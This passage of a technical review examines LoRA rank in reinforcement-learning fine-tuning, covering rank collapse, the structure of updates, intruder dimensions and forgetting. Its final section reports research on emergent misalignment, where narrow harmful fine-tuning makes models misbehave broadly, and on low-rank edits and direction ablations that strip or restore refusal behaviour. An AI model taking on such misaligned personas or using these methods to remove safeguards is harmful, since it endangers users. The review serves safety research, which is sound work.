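Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, got a less favourable result. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. Training at rank 1 left its average score on six mathematics benchmarks unchanged at 40.5%. Ranks 8, 16 and 32 raised it to 42.3%, 43.9% and 42.5%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 44.9%. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum amount of capacity. However, they didn't tune the learning rate for each rank, and three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems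 each. Rank 32 also did worse than rank 16, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise. The experiment shows that rank 1 can fail with training settings that work at higher ranks, but other settings might still work for rank 1.

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites one exception, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback in LLaMA-7B, where LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

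### Counting bits

Thinking Machines Lab had expected rank 1 to be enough because it estimated that reinforcement learning provides little information. In the MATH experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, which gives about 320,000 bits if each reward provides one bit. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times what the rewards provide. Supervised examples provide up to about one bit per token, so 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each could contain up to 10 million bits, more than the adapter could memorise.

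One bit per answer is a maximum for a yes-or-no reward. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the information from $k$ answers to one problem at $k \cdot H(R)$ bits, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward. If the model is right with probability $p$,

$$H(R) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A two-valued reward provides 1 bit at 50% accuracy, 0.29 bits at 5%, and zero if the model never succeeds. At a constant 5% accuracy, the MATH experiment would have provided about 92,000 bits. Rewards with more than two values could provide more than one bit each. Thinking Machines Lab says its estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning described above.

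The estimate also counts only information about which answers earn rewards. Each update depends on every token the model wrote, so the weights also pick up accidental details of the rewarded answers. Morris and colleagues argue that these details mostly cancel out over repeated samples, while the features the reward favours accumulate.

An adapter can also have room for the information without being able to express the change. A limit on bits constrains the total number of parameters but not how they are divided among matrices or ranks. The attention-only adapters had 250 million parameters but did worse than perceptron-only adapters of about the same size.

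Morris and colleagues tested how small an update could be with a method called TinyLoRA, which adds this matrix to the original weights:

$$U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the leading singular components of the original weights, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. The main experiments used two singular components per weight matrix, so each matrix's update could have rank 2 even when the whole model had only a few trainable parameters.

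Training just 13 parameters (208 bits) with reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached only 83%. Reinforcement learning used four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 rewards. Counting one bit per reward therefore greatly overstates the information needed for this improvement.

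However, the size of the improvement depends on the baseline score. In another comparison, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder problems. The average over six benchmarks, which is better evidence, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

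Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The low requirement may therefore reflect the base model's existing abilities as much as the small amount of information in the rewards. Very small updates also make it possible to prove guarantees about performance on new problems, which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does by compressing updates with TinyLoRA.

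If information determined the required rank, more informative rewards would require higher ranks. Gernitis tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project, using one reward per answer, per reasoning step, or per token. The per-token rewards measured agreement with a larger model.

| Rewards | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
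|---|---|---|---|
| One per answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| One per step (peak) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| One per token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 kept up in all three cases. With rewards for each step, accuracy later fell to about zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning, because the models learned to keep adding steps without giving an answer. The test was too small to support Gernitis's conclusion that the results falsify the information account. Each run produced 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens. At one bit per token, that may not have exceeded the capacity of even a rank-1 adapter.

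### When a higher rank fails

If rank 1 is enough, a higher rank should be unnecessary but harmless. Kazakov and Javat found that it could ruin training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems, passing through the data once. At a batch size of 64, accuracy was 76–79% at ranks 1 to 32, fell to 73.1% at rank 64 and then dropped to 4.7% at rank 128. They call this rank collapse. Larger batches, which mean fewer updates in a single pass, made the failure begin at a lower rank:

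| Rank | Batch size 64 (674 steps) | Batch size 128 (337 steps) | Batch size 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

With a second random seed, rank 64 gave nearly the same results and rank 256 failed again. Generating 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised accuracy at rank 256 to only 6.6%.

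At a batch size of 256, accuracy at ranks 64 and above stayed near zero throughout training, so these models never started to learn, although "collapse" suggests that they learned something and then lost it. An abstract for *Structure Over Scale* on the conference website attributed the failures to degenerate solutions that earn rewards without coherent reasoning. The revised paper instead attributes them to a combination of rank, batch size, number of steps, learning rate and the form of the adapter. How widely an update spread across singular components didn't predict failure, since the failed rank-256 run had a wider spread than the successful rank-64 run.

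Thinking Machines Lab had used the same base model and seen no collapse at rank 128. It tuned the learning rate for each condition, while Kazakov and Javat used $10^{-5}$ at every rank. If that rate was too low for high-rank adapters, those adapters might have needed more steps to start learning, which would explain why the failures spread to lower ranks as the number of steps fell.

The factor $1/r$ in LoRA's formula is a difficulty for this explanation, because it should make learning start at the same pace at every rank. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 pieces, all with the same expected first update, and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab confirmed that the early learning curves nearly coincide, although they separate later. Repeating Kazakov and Javat's runs at rank 128 with several learning rates would test the explanation directly.

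Kazakov and Javat recommend two alternatives to plain LoRA. DoRA trains the length and direction of each column of a weight matrix separately, and QuanTA builds a potentially high-rank update from a few small arrays. Their evidence is stronger for QuanTA, which still reached 65.8% at a batch size of 256. They tested DoRA only up to rank 64, where plain LoRA also worked at a batch size of 64. Over three seeds, DoRA averaged 74.4%, QuanTA 75.1% and full fine-tuning 73.2%, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points, so none was clearly the best.

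### Rank and drift

A possible cause of failure at high rank is that a larger adapter lets the model drift too far from its original behaviour. Researchers measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Many training recipes include a penalty on it. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a low rank could do the penalty's job. For a network with one layer and yes-or-no outputs, they derived the approximate bound

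$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of inputs, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting matrices, $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are their changes, and $\|\cdot\|$ is a matrix's largest singular value. With everything else fixed, the limit on drift rises with the rank.

The bound only weakly supports a link between rank and drift. An upper limit doesn't show that drift will increase with rank, and the factor $\sqrt{r}$ comes from a loose step in the proof. A matrix can't lengthen a vector by a factor greater than its largest singular value, whatever its rank, so a tighter version of that step has no $\sqrt{r}$. The theorem also omits LoRA's factor of $1/r$, which would more than cancel $\sqrt{r}$ if the other terms stayed the same.

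Rottman and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps. In all three, drift rose with rank and was about ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below, but accuracy hardly changed. In the smallest model, full fine-tuning without a KL penalty ended with a reward of zero, while rank-16 LoRA did equally well with or without the penalty. This suggests that a low rank can stabilise training, but the experiments used one random seed and the same learning rate for both methods. That rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning, whose best rate is usually about a tenth of LoRA's.

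The table compares high-rank LoRA runs in reinforcement learning.

| Study | Model | Rank | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B-Base | 128 | Tuned | No collapse |
| Gernitis | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 256 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 54.7% (rank 1: 55.0%) |
| Rottman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 128 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 77.6% (rank 4: 76.0%) |
| Kazakov and Javat | Qwen3-8B-Base | 128 | $10^{-5}$ | 4.7% (rank 1: 79.3%) |

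*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, also found no collapse. Average reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 from rank 8 to rank 128.

Drift doesn't seem to explain Kazakov and Javat's failed runs. Rottman and colleagues' models drifted much further at rank 128 without losing accuracy, although they could already follow instructions and had less to learn. The runs that scored near zero throughout training also probably failed to move in a useful direction rather than moving too far. At low rank, Kazakov and Javat's results agree with those of Thinking Machines Lab, since rank 1 scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3% with the same seed. The two studies disagree only about high ranks, where the learning rate and number of steps may matter more than the rank.

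## What finished fine-tuning updates look like

LoRA limits the rank of an update before training begins. Full fine-tuning does not, so researchers can subtract the original weights from the final ones and examine the difference, $\Delta W$. Two papers seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces a low-rank $\Delta W$. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured updates with over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reproduced nearly all of the improvement in reasoning with one singular component of $\Delta W$ per matrix.

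### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices. In the four models for which the researchers report rank, the updates' average rank was 99.2–99.8% of the maximum.

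A matrix can be very sparse and still have full rank. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column, 99.98% of its entries are zero but its rank is 4,096. Conversely, a rank-1 matrix can have no zeros.

Rounding may explain part of both findings. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If training changes such a weight by 0.00005, the stored value stays the same. To see what this can do to rank, suppose a format stores only whole numbers and training produces the update on the left:

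$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4&0.6\\0.4&0.8&1.2\\0.6&1.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left has rank 1 and no zeros. After rounding, a third of its entries are zero and its rank is 3. Small low-rank changes can therefore look sparse and full-rank once a computer has stored them.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that different training runs tend to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. This suggests that the pretrained model partly determines which weights change. Rounding could also contribute. Because bfloat16 stores small numbers more finely, a small change is more likely to survive in a small weight, whatever the seed.

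Another experiment repeated a training run but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting model scored slightly higher than the original on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark (72.2% against 69.8%), and 90.5% of its weights matched the original's. About 80% of the weights were frozen and matched automatically, so only about half of the trainable weights ended at the same value.

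### One component per matrix

Cai and colleagues tested how much of an update a model needs:

1. For each weight matrix, compute $\Delta W$ and split it into singular components.
2. Keep only the component with the largest singular value.
3. Enlarge it until it is as big as the whole update.
4. Add it to the original model and test the result on reasoning benchmarks.

The third step uses the formula

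$$\Delta \hat{W}^{(1)} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top\|}\;\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The paper's introduction, which describes 13 models and 10 training methods, reports that the models with one component per matrix had on average 99.17% of the reasoning ability of the fully trained ones. The abstract describes eight models and seven methods. These smaller counts match the main experiments, which cover five reinforcement learning methods, supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). The appendix covers the additional methods.

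This result doesn't contradict the finding of nearly full rank, because the two papers measured different senses of rank.

| Sense of rank | What the researchers found after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 99.2–99.8% of the maximum |
| Effective rank | High: the top component holds only about 4% of the sum of squared singular values, and the top 1% of components hold about 13% |
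| Functional rank | One enlarged component per matrix is enough for mathematics benchmarks |

The figures for effective rank come from a model that Cai and colleagues trained with DAPO, a method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The update's top component had 19.3% of the update's size on average, and squaring this gives the share of about 4%. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, also found that the effective rank stays substantial in models trained this way.

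### What the enlargement does

In the DAPO model, the top component had to be made about five times larger to match the size of the whole update. Accuracy was highest when the component was roughly 0.7 times the size of the whole update, still more than three times its original size. Ye and colleagues say the component would be too small to have an effect if it were not enlarged.

So the top component can produce the improvement when enlarged, but at its original size in the trained model, it can't be the only part of the update responsible. When Cai and colleagues tested components one at a time, the top one worked best, but several others with large singular values also helped considerably. The trained model probably combines many components with similar effects, much as several different directions can each make a model refuse.

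Cai and colleagues' score also makes the result look a little stronger than it is. They divide the one-component model's accuracy by the fully trained model's, so a model can score well without any of the improvement from training. In one DAPO run, accuracy on MATH-500 was 62.25% after 5% of training and 80.95% at the end, so the early model would already score 77%. A score of 99.17% would still correspond to about 96% of the improvement after that point.

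A single component may work so well partly because the original model can already solve many of the problems. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of each answer from a one-component model and had the original model write the rest. The original model then came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model. The words that changed most were openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "Wait". This fits Morris and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning mostly changes the style of answers.

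### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

Cai and colleagues ran the same test on models trained in other ways. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last four columns show accuracy on MATH-500 as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

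| Training method | Top component's share of update size | Top component only | Top 10% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 46.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 10.5% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 62.3% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| DAPO | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

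The very low scores for supervised fine-tuning don't simply mean that useful information is missing. Cai and colleagues started that training from the same base model as the DAPO run, which reached 62.25% after only 5% of training. A score of 2.5% is so low that the enlarged component must have damaged the model. That component grew about thirteenfold, compared with about fivefold for DAPO, and the supervised update was also much larger to begin with. (The main text says that supervised updates were one to two orders of magnitude larger than those from reinforcement learning. The appendix gives average sizes of 10.75 and 0.01, a difference of three.)

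The last column is better evidence that supervised updates need more components. With 90% of the components kept, the update should need little or no enlargement, yet the supervised model still had less than half of its full accuracy.

The intermediate results for on-policy distillation and DPO suggest that reinforcement learning isn't the whole explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues' sparsity results suggest that the training text also matters. A model may need only small changes when it trains on text it was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 7–8% unchanged. Penalising drift from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

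Ye and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for rank-1 dominance. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is an output-side error vector times an input vector, $\delta x^\top$, which has rank 1. But training adds up the gradients of many tokens, and a sum of different rank-1 matrices can have any rank. Supervised fine-tuning gradients have the same form, so the argument can't explain why the two kinds of training give different results.

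### What the other components do

To test whether the components below the top one are noise, Ye and colleagues interrupted reinforcement learning every 10 steps, replaced the accumulated update with its enlarged top component, and resumed training. They did this with a Qwen model on an arithmetic game and a Llama model on grade-school word problems. The interrupted runs earned clearly lower rewards during training than ordinary runs, but did almost as well on test problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components had raised the training reward without helping on new problems, an effect they call implicit reward overfitting. Two runs on small models are limited evidence for a general pattern.

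The same discarded components seemed to matter for other abilities. In finished models, Ye and colleagues kept only the top component of each update and enlarged it. One Qwen2.5-7B model's instruction-following score fell from 78.2 to 74.6, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.3 to 71.2. Safety scores also fell in most of the models. Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded components preserve these abilities.

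A simpler explanation for these losses is that enlarging the top component damaged abilities the model already had. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has none of the reinforcement learning update, scored 78.7 and 74.6 on the same tests. If that was the starting model, it had these abilities before the update. The other components may then have been needed only to offset the damage, or not at all. Adding the top component at its original size would help to separate these explanations.

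Ye and colleagues also argue from the singular values that the smaller components aren't random. After a large first value, the values drop quickly and then decline almost in a straight line. But the singular values of a large square matrix of independent random numbers decline in much the same way, so the tests of behaviour are more informative than the shape of this curve.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

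Cai and colleagues found that the top component also changes steadily during training, and used this to predict a finished model from an early one. The model predicted after 40% of a DAPO run averaged 53.31% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 53.38% for the full run. For two other methods, the predicted models scored about two points below the full runs.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, made predictions from even less training. They too describe their finding as rank 1, but they mean something different. They flattened each saved version of $\Delta W$ into a long row of numbers, stacked the rows in order, and took the top singular component of the resulting table. This component gives a fixed pattern of change, $D$, and a number $c_t$ for how far the weights had moved along it by step $t$:

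$$\Delta W_t \approx c_t D$$

The table of saved versions has rank 1 if every update is a multiple of $D$, but $D$ itself can be a full-rank matrix. The finding is therefore about how the weights move over time, and we can infer little from it about the rank of the finished update.

Wei and colleagues fitted a straight line to $c_t$ over the early steps and extended it to predict later weights. Their full runs had 500 steps.

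| Model | Share of training used | MATH accuracy, predicted weights | MATH accuracy, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

For the two smaller models, these were the best results among four choices of how many early steps to use. The other choices were also within about two points of full training at step 500.

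The prediction often failed when Wei and colleagues extended the line further. With 50 early steps from the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 84.7% at predicted step 500 but only 22.7% at predicted step 1,000. Using more early steps improved results for that model but worsened long-range results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Wei and colleagues also offer geometric evidence. In a representative matrix, the top component held 81.4% of the variance in the first five, and in most matrices a straight line fitted $c_t$ with an $R^2$ above 0.98. However, a path of independent random steps in a space with very many dimensions would give similar values, about 84% and 0.96. The accuracy of the predicted models is much stronger evidence of a consistent direction, since extending a random path wouldn't be expected to make a model better at mathematics.

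### Different updates for the same task

Training runs can each follow a steady path without following the same path. Ye and colleagues compared a rank-1 LoRA update from reinforcement learning with the top component of a fully trained update. The two had an overall cosine similarity close to zero, but their output directions were more alike than their input directions.

Both results are possible because the cosine similarity between two rank-1 matrices is the product of two others. For $ab^\top$ and $uv^\top$, with all four vectors of length 1, it is

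$$(a \cdot u)(b \cdot v)$$

If the output directions have a cosine of 0.4 and the input directions have a cosine of 0.02, the overall similarity is their product, 0.008. Ye and colleagues suggest that the errors that training sends back to a layer's output have fairly consistent directions, while the layer's inputs vary with context. A low-rank matrix responds to only a few input directions, so it may fit changes on the input side poorly.

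Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared pairs of publicly released mathematics models that different projects had trained from the same original model. In almost every layer, the two models' updates were nearly at right angles. This is consistent with the finding that separate runs tend to change the same weights. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights but are at right angles.

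The difference matters for model merging, which combines separately trained models without further training. The simplest method averages their weights. Wu and colleagues did this with two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, which had scored 72.5% and 80.1% on the MATH benchmark. The merged model scored 63.0%, lower than the 71.5% scored by the original model both were trained from. Averaging two supervised models gave 71.9%, about the same as the better of the two.

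Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to each run finding its own "shortcut" through the space of possible weights. The evidence doesn't isolate that cause, because the projects used different data and training methods. Supervised models don't always merge well either. Averaging a pair with 1.5 billion parameters gave 45.3% on MATH, below the mean of the two models' scores. Repeating one training run with several seeds, then comparing and merging the results, would be a cleaner test.

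### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change a weight matrix in different ways, even when they teach a task equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix $W + \Delta W$ with those of the original $W$. After full fine-tuning, the leading vectors were still close to the original ones, but after LoRA, some were unlike any of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions.

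A singular vector $y$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the original singular vectors and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. It may seem impossible for a vector to be unlike all the $x_i$, since together they span the whole space. But in 4,096 dimensions, a vector can have a cosine of just 0.016 with each of them.

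Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten leading singular vectors of each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B models that other researchers had fine-tuned on code or mathematics, they found intruders at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. In RoBERTa, a smaller model for classifying text, they consistently found them at ranks up to 16. They found almost none after full fine-tuning, or after LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders. The number grew with the amount of training data before levelling off, and the random seed made no difference.

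### When an intruder appears

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adding vectors at right angles to the original ones imitates the effect well. Suppose a matrix's largest singular values are 10, 8 and 6, and training adds a component of size 9 in a new direction. The list becomes 10, 9, 8 and 6, and the 9 is an intruder. A component of size 0.5 would be far down the list. An addition reaches the top ten only if it is larger than roughly the tenth original singular value.

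Random-matrix theory gives a sharper threshold for an idealised case. Take a very large square matrix of independent random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, and add an unrelated rank-1 component of size $\theta$. The largest singular value becomes

$$\sigma_{\max} = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } \theta \le 1 \\ \theta + 1/\theta & \text{if } \theta > 1 \end{cases}$$

Up to a size of 1, the addition is hidden among the random components. At a size of 2, it produces a singular value of 2.5, and the new leading vector has a cosine of 0.87 with the added direction. Trained weight matrices aren't random and have large singular values of their own, so these figures are only a rough guide to them.

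The threshold also suggests why very high ranks avoid intruders. In this example, one component of size 8 is far above the threshold, but if training spreads the same total change over 64 equal components, each has size 1 and none stands out. Real LoRA updates must spread their change less evenly, since intruders still appear at rank 256.

Full reinforcement learning updates are probably too small to cross such a threshold. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.6, while Cai and colleagues' DAPO updates had an average size of 0.01. LoRA might produce larger updates, and Shuttleworth and colleagues' main experiments used supervised training, so intruders may or may not appear when reinforcement learning uses LoRA.

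### Intruders and forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. To test whether intruders cause it, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the intruders' singular values after training and left the rest of the matrix alone. The models became much better at predicting the kind of text they were originally trained on, and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Shrinking other singular values didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that intruders cause much of the forgetting in models trained with LoRA, and that performance on the new task depends little, if at all, on keeping them at full strength.

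Intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning produces almost none and usually causes more forgetting than LoRA. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues used LoRA to train a model on several tasks in succession, intruders accumulated and the model tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than it did with full fine-tuning.

LoRA models trained with different learning rates and values of $\alpha$ reached nearly identical accuracy on the new task but forgot very different amounts, sometimes more than after full fine-tuning. For each setting of $\alpha$ and the learning rate, the models that kept the most of their earlier ability had the fewest intruders. Two models with equal scores on a task can therefore have changed in very different ways internally, and the differences may show up only on other tasks.

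## Whether safety training occupies a low-rank part of the weights

Later fine-tuning can damage safety training. Many proposed defences assume that safety occupies a small subspace of the weights, which a developer could protect before anyone trains the model further. This means assuming both that a low-rank change can alter safety behaviour and that some low-rank part of the weights is used only for safety. Evidence for the first claim may not support the second, because a rank-1 change might stop a model from refusing by damaging something the model uses for every task.

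### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Much of the evidence that low-rank changes are enough comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

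Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, reports that Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that rank-1 LoRA adapters can produce emergent misalignment in models of several sizes and families. Low rank made the misalignment worse in one model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at several ranks, asked it Betley and colleagues' eight questions, and used a judge model to count the answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

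| Training | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn a dedicated way of writing insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious "persona" that the model can already represent and that also writes such code. In support of this, LoRA updates pointed along the persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as random updates of the same size, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

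The pattern may not be general. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment at any rank. The rank-1 adapter also made the 32-billion-parameter model less coherent, so it may have disrupted the model in other ways too.

With other data, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that misalignment rose steadily from rank 4 to rank 128. Full fine-tuning on its dangerous datasets produced misalignment rates of 17–37%. Drake and Eberstadt got about 22% from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Their explanation is that openly harmful advice is closer to the malicious persona than insecure code is, so even a model with plenty of capacity learns the persona from it.

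Small updates can also improve safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a correction with 20 singular components restored a model's safety after harmful fine-tuning. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), training 0.24% of Gemma-2-2B's parameters made its answers safe 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the developer's safety-trained version. A low-rank change can therefore remove or add safety behaviour, but this doesn't show that the directions it changes affect only safety.

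### How much one direction explains

If many kinds of harmful training moved a model along the same direction, developers could monitor or remove that direction. Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of such a shared direction in 2025. They computed difference-in-means directions from misaligned and aligned answers in several fine-tuned models, and most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8. According to Syed, ablating a direction taken from one model also reduced misbehaviour in other models that started from the same original but were trained differently.

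Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that the agreement depends on the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine between the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice was 0.77, but between the medical and insecure-code directions it was −0.04. The format of the data partly explains the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it, the cosine with the original medical direction was only 0.46. Changing a dataset's format without changing its content also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

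Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Ablating the medical-advice direction cut misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Since the two directions are nearly perpendicular, this increase is hard to explain if a single direction controls misalignment. Li and colleagues didn't ablate a random direction for comparison, so the increase could also be a side effect of disturbing the model.

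The share of misalignment that ablation removes also varies. It was 71% in Li and colleagues' model and about half in Drake and Eberstadt's, where the misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%. Nadaf ablated a low-dimensional subspace from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to give bad advice, which removed 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17–52%).

Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a partly shared subspace. The directions they found in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, but this fell to 0.31 after they rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also argues for several dimensions, because the top ten principal components accounted for 60–70% of the variation in activations for misaligned responses.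 That figure is hard to interpret without the same measurement for ordinary responses, whose activations may be just as concentrated.

Directions seem to transfer even less well between model families. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and used linear maps to carry each model's direction into the others. Steering with a mapped direction often reduced the effects of the training, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length worked about as well. Syed measured these effects by how often the models put code into answers to non-coding questions, which is a symptom of this training but isn't necessarily malicious.

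Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately.

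### A small part that refusal depends on

The best-known evidence that safety has its own part of the weights comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. For each weight matrix in two Llama 2 chat models, they found the output directions that mattered most when the model refused harmful requests, and those that mattered most when it followed ordinary instructions. They then isolated the part of the safety directions perpendicular to the ordinary ones.

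In a two-dimensional example, suppose a matrix's output is $(1, 0)$ on ordinary prompts and $(0.8, 0.6)$ when the model refuses.

| Edit | Ordinary output becomes | Refusal output becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole safety direction | (0.36, −0.48) | (0, 0) |
| Remove only its perpendicular part | (1, −0.48) | (0.8, 0) |

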